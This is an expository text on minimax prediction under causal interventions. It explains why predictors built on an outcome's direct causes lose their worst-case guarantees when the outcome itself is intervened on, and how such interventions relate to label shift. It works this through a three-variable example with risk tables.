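# Worst-case prediction when the outcome or its effects are intervened on

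## Predicting an outcome when the test data come from an intervention

The textbook theory of prediction assumes that the data used to fit a rule and the data it is applied to come from the same distribution. In practice they often do not. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or drivers may behave differently once their insurer starts to monitor them. No rule can be accurate under every conceivable change, so a theory has to state which changes it allows. One approach, which grew out of research on causal inference, describes the changes as interventions in a causal model and looks for the predictor whose error is smallest under the worst of them. Its best-known result is that a predictor using only the direct causes of the outcome is optimal in the worst case when interventions can be made on any variable except the outcome itself. Interventions on the outcome have had far less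 attention. Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, call interventions on the outcome alone important but rarely studied.

### Causal models and interventions

Let Y be the outcome we want to predict, and let X be the covariates, the observed variables a predictor may use. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which expresses that variable as a function of its parents (its direct causes) and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. If Y appears in the equation of another variable, that variable is a child of Y. The descendants of Y, also called its effects, are its children, their children and so on. The equations contain no loops, so no variable is its own descendant. Unless stated otherwise, the noise terms are independent of one another. This rules out hidden confounding, where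 an unobserved variable influences two observed ones.

An intervention changes the equation of one variable and leaves the other equations as they were. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the idea that causal equations survive changes elsewhere in the system to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, and later writers call it autonomy or modularity. A shift intervention adds a quantity to a variable's equation but keeps the variable's dependence on its parents. A hard intervention replaces the equation, for instance with a fixed value or a fresh random draw, so the variable no longer depends on its parents. Du and Xiang also consider interventions that change an equation's coefficients or the variance of its noise. Any of these interventions usually changes the distribution of the variable's children, but never that of its parents.

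A model with three variables is enough for most of what follows:

P = e_P  
Y = P + e_Y  
C = Y + e_C

The three noises are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Y's only cause is P, and its only effect is C. For example, P could be a patient's exposure to a pathogen, Y the severity of the illness and C a symptom score. All numbers computed from this model are worked examples, not results from the literature.

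In the training data, before any intervention, Y has variance 2 and C has variance 3. We compare four predictors by their risk, defined as mean squared error.

- P is the parent-based predictor, the expected outcome given the observed cause. Its error is e_Y, so its risk is 1.
- C is the inverse predictor. It solves the child's equation for Y and ignores the noise. Its error is −e_C, so its risk is also 1.
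- (2/3)C is the best linear predictor from C alone. The factor is the covariance of Y and C, which is 2, divided by the variance of C. It shrinks C towards the training mean of zero, because part of the spread in C is noise. Its risk is 2 − 4/3 = 2/3.
- (P + C)/2 is the regression on both covariates. Its error is (e_Y − e_C)/2, so its risk is 1/2. If the noises are Gaussian, no function of P and C does better.

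The parent-based predictor therefore has twice the risk of the full regression on the training distribution. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) note more generally in *Anchor regression* that causal coefficients can never beat ordinary least squares on training data and may do much worse, so any reason to prefer them has to come from their performance on the test data.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, put the problem in a general form. Let I be a class of interventions, and let E_i denote the expectation after intervention i. The worst-case risk of a predictor f is the largest value of E_i[(Y − f(X))²] over the class, and a minimax predictor solves

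min over f of sup over i in I of E_i[(Y − f(X))²].

The solution depends on the intervention class I. If I contains only the intervention that changes nothing, the solution is the ordinary conditional mean, which is (P + C)/2 in the Gaussian version of the example. Christiansen and colleagues use the causal model only to describe training and test distributions, so the model need not be correct about anything else.

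### Why the direct causes are safe

For linear models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues state that the minimax predictor is the vector of causal coefficients if the class contains "all interventions on subsets of variables not including Y". They credit the theorem to Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. The original version, which does not mention causes, takes a set of covariates and considers every test distribution in which Y has the same conditional distribution given that set as it did in training. Over this class, the conditional mean of Y given the set has the smallest worst-case squared error, and a nonlinear version extends this to all continuous predictors. The distribution of Y given its parents stays the same as long as nobody intervenes on Y, so the parents are one such set.

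The first of the argument's two steps is that interventions on covariates cannot hurt the parent-based predictor. They do not change the equation for Y, so the distribution of Y given its parents stays fixed. In the example, Y − P equals e_Y whatever happens to P or C, so the risk remains 1. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) note in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that the risk is constant whenever the noise enters the outcome's equation additively. In other models it can vary, but only because an intervention moves the parents to values at which Y is harder or easier to predict.

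Step two is that some intervention in the class makes all the other covariates useless. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues start from an arbitrary test distribution Q in the class and build a second one from it. The new distribution keeps the joint behaviour of Y and its parents but draws the remaining covariates independently of both. It still belongs to the class, since Y given its parents has not changed. The remaining covariates are now pure noise, so no predictor can beat the parent-based one there, and the parent-based predictor has the same risk there as under Q. Every competitor therefore has a worst-case risk at least as large. (Because the construction copies the parents' distribution from Q, the proof does not need the risk to be constant.)

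In the example, the second distribution comes from a hard intervention that replaces C with independent noise. The table gives the risks when that noise has mean 0 and variance 3 (the training variance of C). It also shows the effects of two shifts.

| Predictor | Training | P shifted by 3 | C shifted by 3 | C replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| (2/3)C | 2/3 | 5/3 | 14/3 | 10/3 |
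| (P + C)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 11/4 | 2 |

Christiansen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by splitting the risk into three terms, which makes it easier to see what the effect of the outcome contributes. Write the outcome's equation as Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ is noise with mean zero. For any predictor g,

E_i[(Y − g(X))²] = E_i[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E_i[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

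The first term is a penalty for departing from f. The second has no subscript because no intervention in the class changes the equation for Y. Only the third can be negative, because C contains e_Y and a predictor that uses C can therefore cancel part of the outcome's noise. For (P + C)/2, the three terms in training are 1/2, 1 and −1, which sum to 1/2. After the hard intervention, the penalty is larger and no noise is cancelled, so the terms are 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 2. Christiansen and colleagues call this kind of intervention confounding-removing, because they treat noise shared between the outcome and the covariates as a hidden variable. They prove that the causal function is minimax if the class contains at least one such intervention.

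### How strong the interventions must be

Large shifts of C have the same consequence as cutting its link with Y, even though they leave the link intact. A shift of size s adds b²s² to the risk of any predictor that gives C the weight b. If s is unbounded, the worst-case risk is finite only when b = 0, and P is then the best remaining choice. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear predictors, the causal function is the unique minimax solution when the interventions create unbounded variation in every direction of the covariates.

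If interventions shift C by at most 1 in either direction, the parent-based predictor P is too cautious. Its worst-case risk is 1, whereas the worst-case risk of (2/3)P + (1/3)C is 2/3. This improvement depends on the bound, because the mixed predictor's risk under a shift of size s is 5/9 + s²/9, which exceeds 1 when s is larger than 2. Christiansen and colleagues show more generally that a predictor tuned to one class of interventions can do worse than the causal function when the true class is wider.

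The best predictor also depends on which variables the interventions act on. If they act on P but not C, the regression (P + C)/2 keeps its risk of 1/2, and the parent-based predictor is needlessly poor. For the general case, Kühne and colleagues define the stable blanket, which consists of the parents of Y, those children of Y that are neither intervened on nor downstream of a child that is, and the other parents of those children. They prove that, under any intervention in the class, predicting from the stable blanket is never worse than predicting from the parents.

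Even the stable blanket can fail to be minimax when the interventions are too weak for step two. In a counterexample from the same paper, Y is a fair coin toss with two children, and interventions act only on the second child. The first child always equals Y when the second is 0, and differs from Y with a probability p below 1/2 when the second is 1. Y has no parents and no usable child, so both the parent-based and the stable-blanket predictor always predict 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4. Interventions on the second child cannot make the first uninformative, and a classifier that uses both children has a risk of at most p(1 − p), which is below 1/4, under every such intervention.

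The literal form of step two is sufficient but not necessary. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) contains a linear design with one cause and one effect in which the effect's equation takes three forms, one with the sign reversed. The causal predictor is the unique minimax linear predictor over the three, although it is optimal under none of them separately. The same happens in the running example if the class contains only the training distribution and its mirror image, in which C = −Y + e_C. The predictor aP + bC has risks that average 1 + (1 − a)² + 3b² over the two. That average is at least 1, with equality only for P, so every other linear predictor has a risk above 1 in at least one of the two distributions, even though C is informative in both.

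### The excluded case

All of these results assume that interventions leave the equation for Y unchanged. Step one uses this assumption directly, and step two needs it because the comparison distribution must preserve the behaviour of Y given its parents. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues justify using the parents only when the interventions are not on the target variable. Christiansen and colleagues exclude direct interventions on Y and any change in its equation. The same condition appears in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), which aims to discover the causes of an outcome from data gathered in several environments. Rothenhäusler and colleagues remark that methods that search for invariant predictors generally do not allow interventions on the target, though their own method, anchor regression, permits some.

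How restrictive this assumption is depends on the application. Peters and colleagues argue that one can often check it. In a gene-knockout experiment, for example, the experimenters know which gene they deleted, so they know whether it is the one whose activity they want to predict. Peters and colleagues concede that in other situations the analyst may not know. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out a further difficulty for prediction. One can use training data to test whether the outcome behaves the same way across the training environments, but not whether it will continue to do so in the test environment.

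The assumption is doubtful in some medical settings. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, consider predicting pneumonia diagnoses from chest X-rays taken at several hospitals. On the usual account, the pathology determines the diagnosis, and each hospital's imaging protocol affects only the image. But if hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, patients with the same pathology can receive different diagnoses. The hospital then directly affects the outcome, and in general no summary of the image makes the diagnosis independent of the hospital.

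A change in the prevalence of a disease can also break the assumption, depending on its source. Suppose the outcome is an infection, with age and vaccination status among its causes and fever and cough among its effects. If infections become more common because the population has aged, the intervention has changed an observed cause and the guarantee still holds. If they become more common because a new strain is spreading, people of the same age and vaccination status fall ill more often than before, so the equation for the outcome has changed. Such a change is related to label shift, in which the distribution of the outcome changes but the distribution of the covariates given the outcome does not. In the running example, the new strain would correspond to adding a quantity to the equation for Y, and P would look exactly as it did in training.

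## What interventions on the outcome do to a predictor built on its causes

How much the parent-based predictor loses when the equation for Y changes depends on the kind of change.

### Four ways to change the outcome's equation

In the running example, the four types of intervention on Y could look like this:

- **Shift.** A new strain of the pathogen adds 3 to everyone's severity, so Y = P + 3 + e_Y.
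- **Noise variance.** Immunity starts to differ more between patients. The average severity at each level of exposure stays the same, but the variance of e_Y rises from 1 to 9.
- **Coefficient.** Doctors vaccinate the most exposed people, who now fall less ill than everyone else, so Y = −P + e_Y.
- **Hard intervention.** A treatment fixes severity regardless of exposure. Y becomes an independent draw with the same mean (0) and variance (2) as in training.

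The types of intervention overlap. Du and Xiang point out that a shift is a change in the coefficient of a covariate that always equals one. The hard intervention above amounts to setting the coefficient on P to 0 and raising the noise variance from 1 to 2.

None of the four interventions changes the equations for P and C. The table lists the resulting risks, along with the risk of always predicting 0 (the training mean) for comparison.

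| Intervention on Y | P | (P + C)/2 | C | Constant 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Shift by 3 | 10 | 2.75 | 1 | 11 |
| Noise variance raised to 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Coefficient changed from 1 to −1 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Hard, mean 0, variance 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first three columns follow from r, the mean square of Y − P, which is the risk of the parent-based predictor P. The error of the regression (P + C)/2 is half of (Y − P) − e_C, so its risk is (r + 1)/4. The error of C is −e_C whatever the equation for Y, so its risk stays at 1. Of these three predictors, P is best when r is below 1/3, C is best when r is above 3, and the regression is best in between.

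An intervention on the outcome can therefore also help the parent-based predictor. If the noise variance falls to 1/4, P has a risk of 1/4, the full regression has a risk of 5/16, and C still has a risk of 1. The full regression is not a safe alternative to P, because its risk also grows without limit as the noise variance increases, though more slowly.

In the last two rows, P does worse than a constant. Under the hard intervention, the predictions still vary with exposure although severity does not, which makes the risk 1 higher than the variance of Y. When the coefficient is reversed, P predicts high severity for the people who are least ill. Exposure is still informative in that case, since −P would have a risk of 1, but an analyst who relies on the training relationship would do better to ignore exposure.

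### Where the optimality argument breaks

The first step of the optimality argument is that no intervention in the class can increase the parent-based predictor's error. This step always fails when interventions can change the equation for Y, even if they change only the noise variance and leave the expected outcome given P unchanged.

The three-term decomposition of Christiansen and colleagues shows where the added error comes from. Intervening on the outcome can change the second term, the mean square of ξ = Y − f(X), and a shift by 3 raises it from 1 to 10. The other two terms are zero for the parent-based predictor, so its error rises by the same amount. For (P + C)/2, the three terms change from 1/2, 1 and −1 to 11/4, 10 and −10. The third term cancels the second because C also contains the shift.

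The hard intervention also changes the third term for predictors that don't use C. When nobody intervenes on Y, ξ is independent of the parents, so the third term is zero for any function of P. Under the hard intervention, ξ equals Y − P, which is negatively correlated with P. For the constant predictor 0, the terms are then 1, 3 and −2, which sum to 2. Cutting the link between Y and its effects is therefore no longer enough to make the causal function the best choice.

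The second step of the argument requires a test distribution in which all covariates other than the parents are useless. If the class contains only interventions on Y, no such distribution exists, because C equals Y + e_C in every member of the class. The second step then fails too, and P is not minimax. For example, over a class consisting of the training distribution and the shift by 3, P has a worst-case risk of 10 and C has a worst-case risk of 1.

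If the class also contains interventions that replace C with noise, part of the second step still holds. For every change to the equation for Y, the class then contains a version in which C is uninformative, so using C cannot lower the worst-case risk below what is possible with P alone. This reduces the problem to predicting Y from P, but the function of P learned in training may not be the best one.

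Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, simulate a case in which the robust and causal coefficients differ. X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂ with a coefficient of −1, and a hidden variable influences both X₁ and Y. A second environment shifts X₁, X₂ and Y. The causal coefficients on X₁ and X₂ are 1 and 0. Their method uses the differences between the two environments to determine which changes to guard against. As protection increases, the coefficients approach a point where small changes in them do not alter, to first order, the difference between the risks in the two environments. They estimate this limit as 0.44 and −0.92, which puts most of the weight on X₂, the effect of Y.

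The shift on Y causes the gap. Without that shift, their equations give a limit of exactly 1 and 0, even with the hidden variable and the other two shifts left in place. In the running example, the same calculation from the training distribution and any one of the four intervened distributions in the table always gives a limiting weight of 0 on P and 1 on C.

Berarducci and colleagues also prove that the limit has a causal meaning under three conditions. The first is a technical condition that makes the limit unique. The second is that the expected outcome given its causes is linear and the same in every environment, though the rest of the outcome's distribution given its causes may vary. The third is that the expected product of each covariate with the residual Y − f(X) is the same in every environment. Raising the noise variance in the running example satisfies the second condition but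 violates the third, because the expected product of C and e_Y rises from 1 to 9. If P were the only covariate, both would hold. A change in the outcome's noise therefore preserves this kind of causal meaning only if no covariate is an effect of the outcome.

### Predicting from the causes alone

A predictor can lose its guarantee in two senses. Its risk may no longer be constant, or another predictor may have a smaller worst-case risk. Both happened at once in the example so far because C was available. To separate them, suppose an analyst observes only P.

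Du and Xiang regard this problem as ill-posed. They require Y to have at least one child, because otherwise the covariates contain no information about how Y's equation has changed. The running example supports their point about information. P has the same distribution in every row of the table above, so an analyst who sees only P cannot tell the rows apart. An analyst who also sees C can, because each intervention changes the distribution of C or its relationship with P. The shift moves the mean of C from 0 to 3, and the larger noise variance raises the variance of C from 3 to 11. The other two interventions change the covariance of C with P from 1 to −1 in one case and to 0 in the other.

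If the equation for Y can change without limit, every predictor has infinite worst-case risk, so the minimax criterion cannot rank them. If the changes are bounded, the criterion gives a definite answer even among predictors that use only the causes of Y. That answer depends on the type of change.

Suppose first that interventions add a constant s to the equation for Y, with s anywhere between −D and D. Any function of P can be written as P + h(P), and its risk under the shift s is

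1 + E[(s − h(P))²].

The average of the risks at s = D and s = −D is 1 + D² + E[h(P)²]. The larger of the two risks is at least this average, so no function of P has a worst-case risk below 1 + D², and only the parent-based predictor (h = 0) attains that bound. It therefore remains minimax, although its risk is no longer constant. For D = 3, its worst-case risk is 10.

This depends on the shifts being symmetric. If the analyst knows that a new strain can only make the illness worse, and by at most 3, the minimax predictor is P + 3/2. Its worst-case risk is 13/4, compared with 10 for P.

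Changes in noise variance do not cause this complication. They leave the expected outcome given P unchanged, so no function of P predicts better than P itself in any test distribution, however large P's risk becomes.

Changing the coefficient has a different effect. If the true coefficient is b, the predictor cP has a risk of 1 + (b − c)², which is largest when b is at the end of the allowed interval further from c. The minimax choice of c is therefore the midpoint of the interval, and the averaging argument used for shifts shows that no nonlinear function of P does better. The training coefficient is minimax only if it is that midpoint. For example, the minimax predictor is P/2 if b can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the constant 0 if b can be anywhere between −1 and 1.

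Changing the coefficient b also removes the protection against interventions on P itself. The risk of cP is 1 + (b − c)²E[P²]. When b changes to 3/2, the predictor P has a risk of 5/4, which rises to 7/2 if P also shifts by 3. If b can vary and P can be arbitrarily large, every predictor has an infinite worst-case risk.

Under hard interventions that make Y independent of P with mean 0 and variance v, a predictor f(P) has a risk of v + E[f(P)²], so the constant 0 is the best choice for every v. If the class also includes the training distribution, whether the constant 0 remains minimax depends on v. It does if v = 2, where its risk is 2 in both distributions, but if v = 1, the minimax predictor is P/2, with a risk of 5/4 in both.

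| Interventions on Y | Minimax predictor from P | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift between −3 and 3 | P | 10 | 10 |
| Shift between 0 and 3 | P + 3/2 | 13/4 | 10 |
| Noise variance up to 9 | P | 9 | 9 |
| Coefficient between 0 and 1 | P/2 | 5/4 | 2 |
| Coefficient between −1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Hard, mean 0, variance up to 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

In the rows where P is still minimax, this is because the possible changes either have no preferred direction around the training equation or leave the expected outcome unchanged. This is a weaker basis than a stable mechanism, and it holds only if the analyst has described the possible changes correctly.

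### The reply that a cause is missing

Defenders of causal predictors can answer that examples like these are misdescribed. Physical and biological mechanisms are often stable, and an apparent change in the outcome's equation may really be a change in an unrecorded cause. Peters and colleagues state that invariance holds for the complete set of direct causes and can fail when the analyst leaves some of them out. On this view, illness still arises in the same way after the new strain appears, because strain was already a cause of severity, and the remedy is to measure it.

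To fit this reply into the running example, suppose the noise e_Y consists of an unrecorded cause S and a remainder, each with variance 1/2, so that Y = P + S + remainder. The training distribution of P, Y and C is the same as before. If S increases by 3, an analyst who has not recorded S sees a shift in the equation for Y, and the risk of P rises to 10. An analyst who has recorded S can use P + S, which has a risk of 1/2 before and after the change. The same event is an intervention on the outcome for the first analyst and on a covariate for the second. Christiansen and colleagues note a related difficulty in their framework, where even an intervention on a covariate may amount to an intervention on a hidden variable that enters the outcome's equation. Their results do not cover such cases.

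Any change to the outcome's equation can be redescribed as a change in an additional cause, if need be a variable that records which environment a case comes from, so in that sense the reply is always right. But the redescription helps with prediction only if the analyst knows the value of the extra cause for each new case and the training data show what that cause does. If the new strain was absent during training, S was the same for every patient, and no amount of training data reveals the effect of S. A variable that records the environment always has this problem, because the training data do not contain a new environment's label.

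So the reply works best when the missing cause varied in training and is easy to measure. For example, if some patients in the training data were vaccinated and the records show which, vaccination explains the reversed coefficient on exposure, and a predictor that includes it can handle the reversal. Slavutsky and Blei raise a harder case, in which hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria. The name of a hospital that wasn't in the training data doesn't help, but a written diagnostic threshold might if thresholds also varied among the training hospitals.

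The measured variable also needs to be the actual cause when the outcome arises. Kühne and colleagues cite evidence from car insurance that drivers behave differently while an insurer temporarily monitors them to set prices, which makes the insurer's predictions worse. Driving style is plausibly a cause of accidents, but the insurer records it during the monitoring period, and later accidents depend on how people drive afterwards.

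Another defence is to assume that interventions on the outcome occur in only a few environments. Peters and colleagues propose looking for covariates whose relationship with the outcome is stable in all but at most V environments, without knowing which ones to leave out. This means testing every sufficiently large subset of environments. With ten environments and V = 2, there are 56 subsets. The procedure can help identify the causes of the outcome, but it offers no protection if the outcome is intervened on in the test environment.

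Intervening on the outcome harms the search for causes less than it harms prediction. The original method of Peters and colleagues reports the covariates common to all invariant sets, and it was not designed for interventions on the outcome. When one occurs, often no set passes the invariance test and the method reports no causes, which is uninformative but not false. Peters and colleagues show that if a wrong set does pass, then under certain assumptions another invariant set contains only direct or indirect causes of Y, so the reported set excludes effects of Y with high probability.

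When all the noise is Gaussian, Y has mean 0, variance 2 and the same relationship with C in both the training distribution and the distribution with the reversed coefficient. The empty set and the set containing only C are therefore invariant, while the sets that include P are not. The two invariant sets share no variables, so the method names neither P nor C as a cause, even though P is one. Someone who has to predict Y must still choose a predictor. Using P because it is the true cause leads to a risk of 5 after the reversal, while (2/3)C keeps its training risk of 2/3. This advantage depends on the variance of Y staying the same.

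### What current methods assume

Much of the work on invariance published in 2026 still excludes interventions on the outcome. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, assumes that the function and the noise distribution in the outcome's equation are identical in every environment, and calls this the standard autonomy postulate. Patel proves that, under two further conditions on how the environments differ, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents of Y and none of its descendants. This result depends on the autonomy assumption, since with the reversed coefficient above, the set containing the child is invariant and the set containing the parent is not.

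Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, make the same exclusion for linear models. They allow almost any intervention on the covariates but require the outcome's causal coefficients and noise distribution to stay fixed. Their method looks for sets of covariates whose regression coefficients and prediction risk are both constant across environments. Even a change in the noise variance of Y therefore disqualifies its true parents, since it raises the risk of P from 1 to 9. A criterion that compares only the expected outcome would accept the parents. Patel notes that the choice of what to compare can weaken an invariance test in this way.

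Testing whether the outcome's relationship with its known causes is stable can be an unreliable way to detect interventions on the outcome, and it provides no information about future environments. In a calibration study, Patel found that two natural test designs rejected truly invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The design Patel finally adopted reduced the problem but did not remove it. A rejection of stability is therefore weak evidence that anyone has intervened on the outcome, unless the test is known to be well calibrated.

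Exceptions to the general practice include the work of Berarducci and colleagues, anchor regression, and DRIG, which extends anchor regression. In anchor regression, environments may act directly on the outcome and on hidden variables, a setting Bühlmann describes as ill-posed for causal inference. Useful worst-case predictions are still possible in this setting, but the resulting coefficients need not be causal.

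In some applications, the parent-based predictor is not a serious option. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, discuss models that estimate a person's or an animal's chronological age from molecular data such as DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA. They start from the usual assumption that the environment has no direct effect on the outcome, but they stress that age changes methylation and not the reverse. All the useful covariates are then effects of the outcome, and a predictor restricted to observed causes could only return the average age in the training data. If the next study recruits older people, that average will be too low, while the effect of age on methylation may be unchanged.

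## When an intervention on the outcome is the same as label shift

When the outcome affects every covariate, as age affects methylation, an intervention on the outcome changes how common each outcome value is but not the distribution of the covariates given that value. This is label shift, for which machine-learning researchers have developed corrections. But interventions on the outcome do not always produce label shift, which can also arise without an intervention.

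### Two factorisations

One can write the joint distribution of covariates and outcome in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y).

Both identities hold for any distribution, but each suggests a different part that might stay fixed when the distribution changes. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Label shift is also called target shift, prior probability shift and, in medicine, prevalence shift.

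Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, illustrates covariate shift with the risk of lung cancer given a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban may change how many people smoke, but not the risk for someone with given habits, so a correct model of that risk stays correct. The guarantee for the parent-based predictor similarly requires that the distribution of Y given its parents alone stays the same.

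In an epidemic, label shift means that the symptoms of the disease have stayed the same and only the proportion of sick people has changed (Lecestre, 2026, *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, but in January the model suddenly flags 5%. The model's probabilities would still be right under covariate shift, but under label shift they are too low in doubtful cases because they still reflect the training rate, so the true rate is probably above 5%.

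*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions that both assumptions can hold at once in the special case where the covariates determine the outcome, so that P(Y | X) is always 0 or 1. Usually, though, an analyst has to choose between the two.

### The argument from cause and effect

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, base the choice on the causal direction. They consider one cause and one effect with no confounders. They assume that the distribution of the effect given the cause, which they call the mechanism, is independent of the distribution of the cause. By this they mean that neither contains information about the other, and that a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

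If X causes Y, the mechanism is P(Y | X), and a change in P(X) produces covariate shift. If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X | Y), and a change in P(Y) leaves it alone. Bayes' rule,

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X),

then implies that P(Y | X) generally changes with P(Y).

Their example of the second case is recognizing handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 leads to the hand movements that produce the image, so the label causes the image. How people write a 7 does not depend on how often they write one, but the best reading of an ambiguous image does. Suppose the only digits are 1 and 7, and a certain scrawl results from 2% of intended 7s and 1% of intended 1s. If the two digits are equally common, the scrawl is a 7 with probability 2/3. If 1s become ten times as common as 7s and people write each digit as before, the probability falls to 1/6.

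Schölkopf and colleagues assume that mechanism and cause are independent in nature, which they find plausible but do not try to prove. An intervention on Y, however, leaves the mechanism from Y to X unchanged by definition, because it changes only the equation for Y. In an application, we still can't be sure that a change in P(Y) came from an intervention on Y alone. For example, a new strain could make pneumonia more common and also change how it looks on an X-ray. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) use the term "manifestation shift" for a change in how a disease appears in the body, and consider it impossible to correct without strong assumptions.

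### Updating a prediction to a new base rate

Under label shift, an analyst who knows the new frequencies of the outcome can correct an existing classifier without retraining it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule. Let p be the training distribution and p′ the test distribution. In training, p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y), and the same identity holds for p′ in the test data. Label shift makes the two left-hand sides equal, so

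p′(y | x) = p(y | x) · p′(y)/p(y) · p(x)/p′(x).

The last factor is the same for every y. One can therefore drop it and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

p′(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · p′(y)/p(y).

The analyst never has to model P(X | Y), which would be difficult if X were an image.

Suppose a medical test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it gives the right result for 90% of people with the disease and 90% of people without it. In a training sample where half the people are ill, a positive result means a 90% probability of disease. Now suppose that only 1% of the target population is ill, while the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The update multiplies the probability of disease, 0.9, by 0.01/0.5, and the probability of no disease, 0.1, by 0.99/0.5. The products are 0.018 and 0.198, which sum to 0.216, so the new probability of disease is 0.018/0.216, or about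 8.3%.

At 1% prevalence, a person with a positive result is still probably healthy. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule is to ignore the test and declare everyone healthy, which is right 99% of the time, compared with 90% for following the test. In *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) make a similar point. They trained a simple neural network on 357 malignant and 322 benign lung nodules, and it classified about 75% correctly. If one nodule in a hundred were malignant, the network would send almost a quarter of the people screened for further examination, and would be less accurate than a rule that always predicts "benign". They conclude that accuracy is a poor measure on its own, since it can favour a rule that uses no information about the patient.

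Saerens and colleagues tested the update on artificial data with two classes. They trained neural networks on equal numbers from each class and applied them to test sets with various class proportions. When the first class made up 10% of the test set, updating with the true proportions raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When the proportions matched the training data, accuracy was 87.0% with or without the update.

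The update requires training examples of every class that occurs in the test data, a classifier whose probabilities are roughly right, and the new class frequencies. If the new frequencies are unknown, the analyst has to estimate them from unlabelled test cases or choose a classifier that is safe across a range of frequencies.

### When the equivalence is exact

If every covariate is an effect of Y and nothing confounds the covariates with Y, any intervention on Y alone is exactly label shift or leaves the data unchanged. The covariates are then a function of Y and of noise terms that are independent of Y, so their distribution given Y = y is the same however Y came to have that value. The result still holds if some covariates, such as the type of scanner, influence the effects of Y but are independent of Y. They only have to stay independent of Y after the intervention.

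In the running example, the conditions hold for an analyst who observes only C. Exposure P is then part of what generates Y. Under each of the four interventions on Y considered earlier, C given Y has mean Y and variance 1. With Gaussian noise, the best predictor of Y from C is (2/3)C in training. It becomes 1 + (2/3)C under the shift by 3, and (10/11)C when the noise variance rises to 9. It stays (2/3)C under the reversed coefficient and the hard intervention, because neither changes the distribution of Y.

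Label shift can also occur when nobody has intervened on Y. If exposure P rises by 3, the joint distribution of Y and C is the same as if the equation for Y had shifted by 3. An analyst who observes only C sees this as label shift, while one who observes only P sees it as covariate shift.

The equivalence fails when there is confounding. Suppose exposure also raises the symptom score directly, so that C = Y + P + e_C, and nobody records exposure. In training, patients with severity Y have an average exposure of Y/2 and therefore an average symptom score of 3Y/2. After the hard intervention, severity is independent of exposure, and the average score given Y is Y. P(C | Y) has changed although the equation for C has not. Treating this problem like an anticausal one, as Castro and colleagues remark researchers often do with confounded problems, would therefore lead to the wrong correction. *Invariant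 and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) studies domains that differ in the distribution of a hidden common cause, and such differences generally change P(X | Y) too.

A less obvious kind of confounding arises when the recorded label is a coarse version of the variable that changed. Suppose the label is a diagnosis, which doctors make whenever severity Y is above 0. Severity then influences both the diagnosis and the symptoms. If a new strain adds 3 to everyone's severity, the average symptom score among diagnosed patients rises from about 1.1 to about 3.1. The change is therefore label shift when the outcome is severity, but not when it is the diagnosis. For the same reason, a medical test with a sensitivity of 90% may not keep it in an epidemic that changes how ill the typical patient is.

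### When causes of the outcome are among the covariates

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that, in practice, the available covariates may include causes of the outcome as well as effects. An intervention on Y then changes P(X | Y), because it changes how the causes relate to Y. The table shows this for an analyst who observes P and C, again with Gaussian noise.

| Intervention on Y | Mean of P given Y | Variance of P given Y |
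|---|---|---|
| None (training) | Y/2 | 1/2 |
| Shift by 3 | (Y − 3)/2 | 1/2 |
| Noise variance raised to 9 | Y/10 | 9/10 |
| Coefficient changed from 1 to −1 | −Y/2 | 1/2 |
| Hard, mean 0, variance 2 | 0 | 1 |

The hard intervention cuts the link between P and Y, so P given Y has the same distribution as P overall. In every row, C given Y and P still has mean Y and variance 1. Therefore, the part of P(X | Y) that stays the same under an intervention on Y is the distribution of the effects given the outcome and its causes.

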